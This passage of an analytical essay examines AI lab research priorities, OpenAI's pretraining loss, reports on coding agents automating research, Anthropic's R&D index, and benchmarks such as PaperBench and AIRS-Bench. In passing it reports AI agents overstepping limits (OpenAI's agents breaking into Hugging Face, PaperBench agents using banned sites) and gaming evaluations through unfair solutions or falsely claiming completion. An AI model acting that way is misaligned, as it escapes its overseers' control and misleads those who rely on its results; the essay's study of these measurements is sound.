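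gw (2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong commenter, had reached a similar explanation from public information in *gw's Shortform*. The post starts from the widespread belief that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. A model known as Spud came around March 2026, close to the bend in METR's fit. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By gw's estimate, GPT-6.2 followed five or six months later, long enough for a very large training run, which outsiders usually put at three to four months. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of accumulated improvements together, and then used computing capacity it had not been able to exploit before.

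gw doesn't claim that this is certain, only that other explanations should have to beat it. Part of it rests on guesses about which model was which. But a rough calculation suggests that the fall needs no exotic cause.

Only the part of the loss above its unavoidable floor can shrink. In the corrected Chinchilla formula, with the best balance of model size and data, that part shrinks in proportion to 1/C^0.178, where C is training compute. OpenAI doesn't know the floor for its own code, so the table tries three values:

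| Assumed floor | Part above the floor at 0.91 | Part above the floor at 0.76 | Compute needed, relative to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 5 times |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 13 times |
| 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 41 times |

Better methods can replace some of this compute. Patel and Han's experiment showed a yearly gain of 1.57-fold from model recipes and data together, while Ho and colleagues estimate a yearly gain of roughly threefold. Over three and a half years, these gains compound to about 5-fold and 47-fold. Progress at the rates of earlier years could therefore account for the whole gap between GPT-4 and 0.76, even without larger training runs.

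The exponent comes from web text and smaller models, so the table is only a rough guide to the size of the effect, but it still supports OpenAI's attribution. Unusually, several years of improvement were delayed and then reached the released base models within a few months, after OpenAI had spent most of 2025 releasing models that favoured low cost and heavy post-training. Epoch AI had expected GPT-5 to be an exception and forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. The lower losses fit that forecast, but can't confirm it without a figure for compute.

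A constant floor also makes the later part of the curve hard to read. With a floor of 0.6, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about 14 times as much compute, whereas with a floor of 0.3 it would take just over twice as much. Pachocki similarly warns that progress in perplexity will appear to slow near the floor, even as each small gain represents a larger leap.

### Sutskever's ages of research and scaling

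In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever, Pachocki's predecessor as OpenAI's chief scientist, called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. During the age of scaling, he said, companies could count on better results from more data, more compute and larger networks. He thought the field was returning to research, but with much bigger computers.

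OpenAI's series starts in 2022, too late to test the 2020 boundary. GPT-3 fits that boundary well, though, because it was an enlarged GPT-2 with almost the same architecture. GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 also fit, since both were larger than their predecessors and had a lower loss.

The years after GPT-4 fit the idea of an "age of scaling" less well. Except for GPT-4.5, the base models OpenAI released from 2023 to 2025 improved very little, and the company scaled up reinforcement learning instead. This was still scaling, but it depended on a kind of training that researchers had only recently made work. OpenAI was also spending heavily on research if nine-tenths of its R&D compute spending in 2024 went on something other than final training runs, much of it on experiments.

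The fall in 2026 is compatible with the return to research on big computers that Sutskever described, but it counts against the idea that pretraining could bring little further improvement. OpenAI credits both research and compute but does not say how much each contributed. Raschka, who had argued throughout 2025 that pretraining was boring but not plateauing, expects the large laboratories to keep investing in it.

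Raschka's missing plot of loss against training FLOP would also help show how OpenAI improved its base models. If the 2026 models lie on the same curve as GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, OpenAI mainly scaled up, but if they lie well below it, research contributed more. Even then, outsiders would not know whether the improvement came from the architecture, the optimizer or the data, since all three can lower loss.

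## What research staff at OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026

OpenAI's loss figures show when its pretraining improved, but not what its staff were working on. Three publications from 2026 give some evidence of what research staff at OpenAI and Anthropic did. Two are OpenAI reports on how its researchers use coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs on request. The third is an Anthropic index that rates how much of the company's own research its model Claude carries out. Both companies set out to measure how far AI has automated AI research, not whether work on architecture had declined, so their categories fit the second question only loosely.

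### Epoch AI's list of research tasks

Measuring how much of a job has been automated requires a list of its tasks. Economists use O*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 occupations in the United States. Its nearest match to a frontier researcher is "Computer and Information Research Scientists". The first task listed for that occupation is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving computer hardware and software, which covers nearly everything a programmer does.

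Epoch AI published a finer list in June 2026. Its researchers gathered more than 60 tasks from earlier studies and their own brainstorming, and grouped them into six phases. The two projects in this table are invented examples:

| Phase | What it covers | A new attention layer | A new filter for web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, continue or fund | Are long documents worth the chips? | Clean the old text or buy more? |
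| Design | Research ideas and engineering plans | Equations for the layer | A definition of good text |
| Build | Code and datasets | Code for the layer | Code for the filter, and the filtered text |
| Run | Training and test runs, hardware, serving | Trial runs | Trial runs |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, outside work | Compare losses | Compare test scores |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, decisions | Advise whoever picks the final design | Advise whoever picks the final data mix |

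Each phase has subdivisions. "Run", for example, has three:

- Monitoring runs means watching training and tests in progress, catching problems and getting a run back to a healthy state.
- Hardware operations means keeping large clusters working, busy and quick to recover. Meta's engineers did this when the Llama 3 run stopped every three hours.
- Inference reliability means keeping the service for users stable and fast.

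Epoch AI also rated every task by how much current AI automates it:

| Rating | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful |
| 1 | Occasional help, such as looking something up |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Does large pieces under close direction |
| 4 | Leads: completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
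| 5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

The ratings are Epoch AI's own, and it calls them quite subjective. It also warns that future systems might advance AI in ways that don't resemble human research, in which case a list of human tasks would miss what mattered.

Its researchers considered sorting the tasks by pretraining, post-training and inference instead. They decided against it because some tasks, such as writing code for experiments, would appear under every stage, while others would fit none well. In practice, training is also more complicated than pretraining followed by post-training. They split a task wherever AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times.

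That rule makes sense for tracking automation, but it makes the list a poor test of the common account. As the invented examples show, a project on attention and a project on web text go through the same six phases, so even a perfect record of staff hours sorted this way couldn't show whether data work had displaced architecture work. It would show more about infrastructure, because cluster maintenance has its own heading.

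### What the agents wrote, January to August

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* sorted the tokens produced by the company's coding agents into Epoch AI's categories. In January, the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and the monitoring of runs, but high-level planning was still a very small share of the total. Code remained by far the largest use, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work*.

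Token counts are a poor proxy for hours of human work. The decision to give an idea 10,000 chips may fit in one sentence, while the program that tests it runs to thousands of lines, so token counts understate planning even where it matters most. Heavy users also dominate the count. In mid-August the median researcher used a little over $600 of agent output a day at OpenAI's list prices, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

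Its other headline measure has a similar weakness. By mid-August the agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. That total includes time spent on hopeless approaches. As the newsletter The Rundown AI points out, it measures how long agents run, not how much useful research they produce.

Agents probably relieved people at OpenAI of some troubleshooting in 2026, though OpenAI gives no figure for the hours saved. According to the September report, several teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken down. Attendance fell during the year, and one team ended its sessions and worked on other improvements to its systems instead. Posts also declined in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-staffed channel that picked up the questions.

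Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight researchers from companies, non-profits and universities before agents could do much of their work. Six stressed the importance of planning and forming hypotheses, but described these as taking little time compared with carrying out the ideas. All eight said that engineering and debugging could be very time-consuming, and this remained a core part of the job even for those who had become more senior.

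One of the eight had spent at least a month writing different versions of sparse attention. This was architecture research, but nearly all of it would have counted as "code" in OpenAI's breakdown. Implementation already took up most of the time in every kind of research two years earlier, so the dominance of code in 2026 is not evidence that OpenAI had stopped designing networks.

Owen also asked researchers what would follow if AI could do certain test tasks, such as replacing the attention in a given program with sparse attention and then fine-tuning and evaluating the result. One thought this would automate work that takes up 60% of their time, while another thought it would save hours or days in a project of several months. Over the next five years, two expected agents to carry out experiments from a description in plain language, but one of the more pessimistic researchers called a productivity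 gain of 20 to 50% an extremely optimistic upper bound.

Two years later OpenAI claimed to have a system that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. If the claim is right, the optimists' forecast largely came true in less than half the time. But eight people are a small sample, and the interviews can't show how staff at the largest laboratories divided their days.

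### From 79% for monitoring to 25% for serving code

OpenAI published a second report, also titled *Research acceleration*, on 18 November. It estimates how often agents finish a task without help. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

The kind of work made at least as much difference as its length. Three of these rates are in OpenAI's own summary, and the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds those for technical questions and environments:

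| Task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives August to October figures for broader categories: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

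Agents failed at building environments more than two times in three. This result matters most for the later history of post-training, because reinforcement learning on long tasks depends on environments. Agents probably failed so often because a faulty environment can look finished. It can run without errors and still reward bad work, like the weak programming tests that DeepSeek had to weed out. According to TechRadar, work that agents appear to have completed often contains mistakes that people must correct.

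These differences also change how researchers divide their time. Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours a week monitoring runs and 20 hours building environments, and agents take over 79% of the first and 29% of the second. The researcher then has about 4 hours of monitoring and 14 hours of environment work left. Environment work has gone from half of the researcher's time on these tasks to 77%, although it has become no more valuable. OpenAI wrote in September that as automation proceeds, the tasks that are hardest to automate take up a larger share of researchers' effort. From 2026 on, a growing share of staff time in post-training or serving could therefore mean only that agents are worse at those jobs.

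### How much of the rise is real?

Staff choose which tasks to delegate to agents, so the average success rate can change even if the agents don't improve. For example, if staff delegated only monitoring, with a 79% success rate, and serving code, with a 25% rate, increasing monitoring from 10% to 40% of assignments would raise overall success from 30% to 47%. OpenAI acknowledges that such changes may explain part of its results, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

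The published rates could also understate the improvement if newer tasks were harder than earlier ones of the same length. In September OpenAI found that researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level tasks. Giving each new model the same set of tasks would separate improvement in the models from changes in the tasks.

The grading is a weakness too. For the September figures, OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether each task had succeeded, and used the time a person would have needed as a proxy for difficulty. It excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes, which probably removed much of the planning and judgement work, where nobody can tell by the end of the session whether the agent was right. OpenAI also counted tasks as successful when a person had helped. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one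 intervention.

Agent use still kept rising. By October the median researcher used $2,400 of agent output a day, and agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each calendar day, up from 0.5 in May. If people work five days a week, that is about 8 agent days for each human working day, compared with 3.1 in mid-August. The Rundown AI cautions that the dollar figures use the prices OpenAI charges customers and don't show what the computation costs the company.

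OpenAI also asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its people. The questions were hypothetical, so the answers may overstate what staff would actually give up. But if they are accurate, the number of people assigned to a subject is a less reliable measure of the effort going into it than it was for GPT-3 or GPT-4.

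### Safety and Alignment, up 77%

The most direct evidence of how staff spent their time is OpenAI's count of documented workweeks by research area. OpenAI reports that workweeks on Safety and Alignment rose by 77% from January to September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. Some of the extra time came from new staff and some from researchers who moved from other work. Growth sped up after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

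The percentage increase doesn't show how large Safety and Alignment was. But because its absolute increase was the largest, any area that was larger in January must have grown by less than 77%, and an area twice as large by less than 39%. If pretraining was one of these larger areas, it shrank relative to safety work during the months when pretraining loss fell fastest. The figure doesn't show whether network design's share of pretraining work rose or fell.

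This growth does not fit neatly into the common account. Part of it fits, because training a model to behave well is post-training and building the software that watches its agents is infrastructure. But after July OpenAI began to demand stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, which extends safety work to pretraining. Raffel's five camps do not include risk reduction, although it was part of the area where OpenAI was adding the most work in 2026.

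Documented time may also overstate the change, because a company records more of its safety work after a serious incident. Some of the 77% could be work that staff were already doing but not recording.

Compute moved for similar reasons. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted where its Astra model could run, after early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the GPUs allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while those for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss. These figures imply that the other models had been using almost three times as many GPUs as the Astra class in the workloads OpenAI analysed. A snapshot of compute from either week would partly reflect security rules, as well as which research OpenAI considered most promising.

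### "An engineering problem"

Earlier in the year, OpenAI's staff had disagreed in public about its priorities. Ten current and former employees told the Irish Times, for *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), that the company had shifted resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. One person familiar with the company's research said it was trying to treat language models as "an engineering problem" and getting very large gains that way. Researchers had to apply for computing credits, and people close to the company said that those not working on language models often got none, or too few to show whether an idea worked.

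Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this description. He said that long-term, foundational research still accounted for most of the company's compute and investment, with hundreds of projects that researchers had started themselves.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The anonymous source said OpenAI was scaling up algorithms as well as compute and data, so "engineering" could include changes to the network. Chen's claim is consistent with Denain and Wu's low estimate for the share of final training runs. But "foundational" is his word, and he could call a large reinforcement learning experiment foundational research while a colleague who wanted the same chips for something unrelated to language models called it product work.

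The employees' complaint about credits is harder to reconcile with a research culture open to new designs. If a proposal for a different kind of network gets too few chips for a proper test, it will look like a failure, and the company will then have a record of such work rarely succeeding. But the employees were complaining about credits for work outside language models, and the accounts include no case of OpenAI turning down a new language-model architecture on these grounds.

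### Who had the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra

For its November report OpenAI asked researchers which ideas had been central to two recent models and who had come up with them. Infobae gives the answers by team:

| Staff | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | All from people | Some developed in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent |
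| Post-training | All from people | All from people |
| Safety monitoring | All from people | All from people |

One pretraining researcher credited Codex with key insights on GPT-6.2 Astra. Another said they came up with the main idea themselves, but it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Both accounts fit Pachocki's remark about AI's part in designing the most recent models.

The answers are recollections by people who have a reason to overstate their own contributions, and it is often hard to tell who first had an idea that came out of a long conversation. The evidence for a change between the two models also comes from a few people's accounts, so the difference between pretraining and post-training staff could be due to chance.

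The credits are still informative about pretraining. A team that only scaled up an old training recipe would have had few central ideas to credit. OpenAI's pretraining staff named several, which is consistent with the company's claim that research as well as compute lowered the loss in 2026. However, the credits are grouped by team rather than by subject, so they don't show whether those ideas concerned the network, the optimizer or the data.

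Researchers told OpenAI that agents still lack research taste, the ability to pick ideas worth pursuing. They also complained of low-quality output that needs close review before anyone scales it up. One pretraining researcher believed they still judged ideas better than agents did but had no confidence that this would last.

One of the people Owen interviewed in 2024 said that when an agent reports that a new architecture failed, the researcher can't tell whether the idea was bad or the agent wrote faulty code. Someone has to check the code before rejecting the idea, and a wrong rejection may never be noticed. The problem is worst for unfamiliar designs, because no earlier result shows what a correct version should achieve.

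### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index in September 2026. Infobae reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August. The share was under 1% in February, according to Anthropic's post on measuring the pace of AI development. Claude "leads" a task if it can complete most of it from a general request while a person supervises, which is close to level 4 on Epoch AI's scale. None of the tasks Anthropic measured had reached full autonomy. Anthropic disclosed in the post that it used its own models to make the ratings.

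A model may overrate work by models in its own family, or misjudge how much a supervisor contributed outside the written record. A consistent bias would distort the 26% figure more than the increase since February. But if Anthropic changed the rating model during that period, the increase would also be less certain.

The share also depends on how one weights the tasks. If Claude led 26 of 100 tasks, and each of those took a person one hour while each of the others took four, Claude would lead only 8% of the work by time.

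Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's 46% aren't comparable. OpenAI's figure is the share of tasks that the agent finished without help, among tasks of a certain length that staff chose to delegate. Anthropic's covers its research and development more widely but allows a supervisor to correct the model along the way. If both used the same definition, either company could have the higher figure. Neither figure shows how much of the agents' work was designing networks and how much was cleaning text.

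Outsiders have not checked most of these figures, but METR has examined Anthropic's pace of progress. Infobae reports that after 11 weeks of review inside the company, METR found Anthropic was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. If that means 80% of the additional speed, Anthropic would have been progressing at about 1.2 times the earlier rate without AI.

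## PaperBench and other tests built from published papers

OpenAI and Anthropic measured their agents on internal company work, so outsiders can't repeat the measurements. Published papers are open to anyone and include their results, so researchers have turned many of them into tests of AI research ability. These tests give the agent very different amounts of help. In CORE-Bench, the agent gets a paper's code and data and must reproduce its results, while in FIRE-Bench it gets only a broad question and must rediscover a finding. *NatureBench* (2026) reviews a dozen paper-based tests and notes that they deal with reading papers or with known findings.

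*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) falls between these two. Agents had to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from the text alone, writing all the code themselves.

### Choosing 20 papers

The OpenAI team started from papers that the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning had selected for talks or special mention. They left out papers that needed several machines, human annotators or closed models such as GPT-4, and papers that mainly presented new software. They also left out papers if at least three-quarters of the authors seemed unlikely to cooperate, for example because they worked at commercial laboratories. They then contacted 42 authors, and 20 agreed to help.

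These choices favour academic research that can run on one machine. Four of the 20 papers are about large language models, four about reinforcement learning and three about probabilistic methods. None of the titles mentions a new basic design for a language model. PaperBench is therefore a test of small experiments on many subjects, rather than of the architecture research that has supposedly declined.

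Each attempt goes through the same steps:

1. The agent receives the paper and some clarifications from its authors. In the first tests it had one Nvidia A10 GPU and up to 12 hours. It may search the web, except for a list of sites that includes the authors' own code.
2. It writes its code and a single script that should reproduce all the paper's results.
3. The testers run the script on a fresh machine, which makes it harder for an agent to pass off the paper's numbers as its own results.
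4. A language model grades the outcome against a detailed list of requirements, which the agent never sees.

Starace and colleagues searched the agents' logs for banned sites. They confirmed 10 cases in 646 runs and scored those runs zero.

### One paper through the rubric

One of the 20 papers introduces functional reward encodings (FRE), a method that prepares a reinforcement learning agent for tasks it hasn't seen before. Its rubric is a tree with 636 entries. At the top is the requirement that the paper has been reproduced, and each level below splits a requirement into more specific ones. One branch runs as follows:

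- the necessary methods work as described
- the FRE architecture is in place
- its encoder–decoder network is in place
- its encoder is in place
- the encoder sorts each reward into one of 32 bins, by rescaling it to between 0 and 1, multiplying by 32 and rounding down

The last entry is a leaf, which the judge marks 1 or 0. A rescaled reward of 0.7 gives 22.4, so it belongs in bin 22. Taken literally, the rule puts a reward of exactly 1 in bin 32, which would be a 33rd bin because the numbering starts at 0. A careful programmer would put that reward in bin 31 instead, and the judge would have to recognise this as correct.

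The FRE rubric has 437 leaves. For 306 of them the judge only reads the code, for 124 it checks that an experiment ran, and for seven it compares a result with the paper's. The rubrics for all 20 papers have 8,316 leaves, of which 3,674 concern code, 4,076 execution and 566 results.

Every entry above the leaves gets the weighted average of the entries directly below it:

score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ).

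Suppose an agent sets up all the data correctly, gets 60% of the credit for the methods, and gets 5% for the experiments and results. With weights of 1, 3 and 4 (only the 3 comes from the real rubric), the total is

(1 × 1 + 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.05) / 8 = 37.5%.

An agent can therefore earn more than a third of the marks while reproducing almost none of the findings. Scores also vary a lot between attempts. OpenAI's o1 got 15.5%, 0% and 6.4% in three tries at the FRE paper.

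### How reliable is the judge?

Grading one attempt by hand takes an expert tens of hours, so Starace and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini as the grader, at about $66 per attempt. They compared its grades with human grades on replications of five papers, using the F1 score, which falls when a grader passes bad work or fails good work. The model scored 0.83, where 1 is perfect and random grading gets about 0.5.

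The judge was best at comparing results (0.94) and worst at assessing code (0.72). This matters because the agents earned most of their marks for code.

### The first scores and the human comparison

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in the main test, averaging 21.0%, while o1 scored 13.2%. Most of the models stopped early, claiming to have finished or giving up on a problem. When Starace and colleagues removed the option to stop and told the agents to work in small steps, o1 rose to 24.4% but Claude fell to 16.1%, so the ranking depended partly on the instructions.

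For comparison, the team recruited eight people who had or were working towards a PhD in machine learning. The team assigned three people to each of four papers, and after a week only the best of the three continued. On the three papers with a full set of results, those who continued scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work.

| | Overall | Code | Execution | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 20 papers | 21.0 | 35.4 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
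| o1 with the revised instructions, 20 papers | 24.4 | 43.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| o1 with 36 hours, 20 papers | 26.0 | 42.4 | 7.4 | 1.4 |
| Best human attempts, 3 papers | 41.4 | 72.4 | 20.4 | 8.9 |

On the same three papers, o1 scored 26.6%. It led the people in the early hours but hardly improved after the first hour, and they overtook it after about a day. The comparison somewhat favors the people, because it uses the best of three human attempts but o1's average, and because the people could use AI assistants.

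Even the best people matched less than a tenth of the published results by weight, so low marks for results reflect the difficulty of the task and the limited time as well as the agents' weaknesses. But the agents hardly tried to run long experiments. Their scripts averaged five and a half minutes, although the limit was 12 hours.

### PaperBench after 2025

These scores come from models that are now far behind the frontier, and later scores are hard to compare with them. A full run with o1 cost about $8,000 before grading, so OpenAI also released PaperBench Code-Dev, in which a model judge reads the code but nobody runs it. o1 scored 43.4% on this version, and its scores on the two versions had a correlation of only 0.48. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) uses a subset of Code-Dev and stops its basic agents after an hour. A high score reported under the PaperBench name may therefore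 mean only that a model judge approved code that was never run.

OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.2-Codex, called a system card, includes a ten-paper version of PaperBench among its tests of AI self-improvement. In the card for the later GPT-5.5, the same section begins with Monorepo-Bench, MLE-Bench (a set of data-science competitions) and an internal test of research debugging.

The best recent evidence comes from a different test, *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), which has 93 tasks in which agents reproduce papers from many sciences. GPT-6 Astra got 59.1% of the available credit, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got 58.2%. A score above 90% counts as a complete reproduction, which Astra achieved on only 13 tasks and Fable on 12. Astra scored 72.7% for modelling, 69.4% for execution and 52.8% for validation.

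Those figures aren't comparable with PaperBench's, because the papers and the grading differ. Average scores ranged from 34% for the design of certain radio components to 84% for computational materials science, so the choice of subjects alone could change the overall average a great deal. The figures still suggest that agents have become much better at running experiments, but that confirming a paper's results remains their weak point.

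### AIRS-Bench

AIRS-Bench (2026), by Lupidi and colleagues, requires the agent to find a method, whereas PaperBench provides one. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026), which uses AIRS-Bench, describes 20 tasks from papers that had reported the best results at the time, in fields such as language modelling, mathematics, bioinformatics and forecasting. The agent gets training data, the test inputs and 24 hours with one Nvidia H200 GPU, but no starting code.

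Because the tasks use different measures, AIRS-Bench converts each result to a normalised score, on which the worst result is 0 and the published best is 100. The figures in *AIRA_2* (2026), a report on a research agent of that name, fit a logarithmic scale. If a perfect result is 1, the formula is

normalised score = 100 × [ln(1 − s) − ln(1 − w)] / [ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − w)],

where s is the agent's result, w the worst result and p the published best. For a code-generation task w is 0 and p is 0.187. The agent's best attempt reached 0.281, so its score is 100 × ln(0.719) / ln(0.813), or 159.

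These are the agent's results on four of the tasks:

| Task | Published best | AIRA₂, average | Normalised average | Attempts above the published best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code generation | 0.187 | 0.231 | 127 | 3 of 3 |
| Code retrieval | 0.611 | 0.504 | 75 | 0 of 3 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to (WSC) | 0.962 | 0.995 | infinite | 4 of 4 |
| The same, on another collection (Winogrande) | 0.854 | 0.909 | 128 | 4 of 4 |

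The infinite score appears because a perfect result leaves an error of 0, which has no finite logarithm. *AIRA_2* warns that perfect results usually come from unfair solutions. This is a serious weakness in a test that scores only the final result. In PaperBench, the judge can at least see how the agent produced its result.

An agent that beats a published result fairly hasn't necessarily made a research advance either. The improvement could come from using a newer pretrained model with the paper's own method. But an agent in AIRS-Bench has to choose an approach, look at its results and decide what to try next, which PaperBench requires much less.

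### A PaperBench task beside frontier work

Epoch AI's list of research tasks, which runs from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings, can be used to compare PaperBench with jobs at a frontier developer.

| Frontier work | Does PaperBench exercise it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code for an experiment | Yes | The agent starts from an empty folder |
| Computing and comparing results | Yes | 566 leaves check results against the papers |
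| Running experiments and fixing faults | In part | One GPU, and short runs |
| Preparing data | In part | The papers mostly use small, existing datasets |
| Planning the work | In part | The agent sets the order, but the paper supplies the question and the method |
| Operating a cluster | No | The selection left out papers that need several machines |
| Building a data pipeline at scale | No | No task involves trillions of tokens of raw text |
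| Maintaining a large shared codebase | No | Each attempt starts a new, separate program |
| Deciding what to scale up | No | No larger run follows |

The gaps at the bottom of the table are large parts of frontier work that these tests don't cover, such as keeping Llama 3's cluster running or preparing GPT-4's training data. AIRS-Bench gives agents some choice of method, but it uses a single GPU, so the last four rows would be the same for it.

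Still, writing code for experiments is by far the largest use of agents at OpenAI, so the top rows matter too. A more serious gap is deciding what to scale up, because that depends on judgement, while the other three missing kinds of work could in principle become engineering tests with measurable results. A test built from a paper can cover that judgement too, if the agent gets only the paper's question.

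### Six days on an unpublished question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran what they call shadow evaluations. They gave agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers or remember them from training. Those researchers wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, helped set the budgets, and graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers.

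The questions were these:

- Can researchers break a language model's persona down into separate traits, and control these by changing the model's parameters?
- TabPFN is a Transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. How can a program tell, without knowing the right answers, that its predictions on new data have become much less accurate?

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on both. Each agent had $3,000 for model use, additional GPU credits, and full web access. The original deadline was five days, but Kirgis and colleagues gave the agents a sixth day after both submitted papers that their own reviews had rejected.

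The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty GPU machines and produced complete papers. People intervened only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. This surprised the 11 collaborators who had predicted how the engineering would go. Nine of them had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

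The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the TabPFN paper 1. They found the agents' opening ideas sensible, and similar to their own early ones. The trouble came afterwards, and Kirgis and colleagues group it into five failures:

- The agents misjudged what a good paper needs. They relied on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings.
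- They responded to criticism without imagination. In 15 rounds of review, their own AI reviewer never accepted a draft, but they mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims.
- They didn't start again when an approach failed. The TabPFN agent dropped six ideas within 14 hours and never tried another, with more than 100 hours left.
- They used their resources badly. Both left more than half of the $3,000 unspent.
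- They lost track of instructions. Both papers broke the page limit, and the persona agent ended its exploration after five hours, having planned about 42.

### Judgement and engineering

When an agent codes the FRE encoder for PaperBench, the paper specifies 32 bins. The agent doesn't have to decide whether 32 is a good number or whether the method is worth another week of work. In the shadow evaluations, the agent had to make those choices itself, and one bad choice could spoil a paper even if all the code was correct.

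The TabPFN agent's main mistake was of this kind. It tested six signals from inside the model, found none useful, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "highly non-scientific". The same experiments might have scored well on a rubric for the code.

An agent that tries each idea once on a small dataset will throw away many good ones, and an honest, accurate report of its results won't reveal the mistake. Suppose a signal gives the right answer 60% of the time, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The agent tests it on 50 cases and keeps it only if guessing would do as well less than 5% of the time. The signal then needs at least 32 right answers, which it will get only about one time in three. On 400 cases, it would pass about 99% of the time.

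*Beyond Final Scores* (2026), which evaluates agents on long research tasks, also finds them excellent at optimising engineering but limited in novelty. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. This agent did find a dataset with a real rather than artificial shift, but it too made no original contribution. It managed its budget badly in the opposite way, spending the $3,000 in just over two days, most of it before it began a larger test of one idea.

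### Two papers and their reviewers

Two papers are a very small sample. Agents that succeeded on half of all such questions would still fail both of these a quarter of the time. The detailed logs are more informative than the count because they show the same mistakes in separate runs, but two questions can't represent AI research as a whole.

The reviewers weren't neutral either. They knew that an AI had written the papers, had answered the same questions in their own way, and were co-authors of the evaluation. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, and they have released the reviews for others to check. The AI reviewers raised many of the same objections, which makes simple prejudice a less likely explanation. But the AI reviewers rejected nearly every paper, so it is unclear whether they would have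 recognised a good one.

Some of the failures may also come from the setup. The software bug forced the persona agent to restart five times and the TabPFN agent 14 times, and the TabPFN agent lost some of its accumulated context each time. The agents also had to submit a paper even if they found nothing worth publishing. Both models are older than GPT-6 Astra, and the team could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research.

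It is also unclear how much frontier work resembles these questions. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of it depends on open-ended research and how much on improving a fixed measure. For pretraining staff, the loss is such a measure, and agents have already beaten people at speeding up the training of a small GPT-2-style model. But someone still has to judge which improvements from small runs to try in a larger model, where some, like HybridNorm, fail.

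## PostTrainBench and other tests built from developers' work

Tests built from papers leave out much of what frontier staff do, so some researchers have based tests on developers' jobs. METR did this in 2024 with RE-Bench, a set of seven hand-made research engineering tasks such as making a GPU program faster. Each task comes with a working solution to improve, a machine with one to six H100 GPUs, and a way to measure progress. METR gave the same tasks to human experts under the same conditions. With two hours per task, the best agents of the time scored four times as high as the experts. The experts narrowly led at eight hours and scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours.

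Those agents are long out of date. RE-Bench also sets the goal in advance and keeps each task separate. Later tests more closely resemble particular stages of building a model.

### Ten hours with a base model

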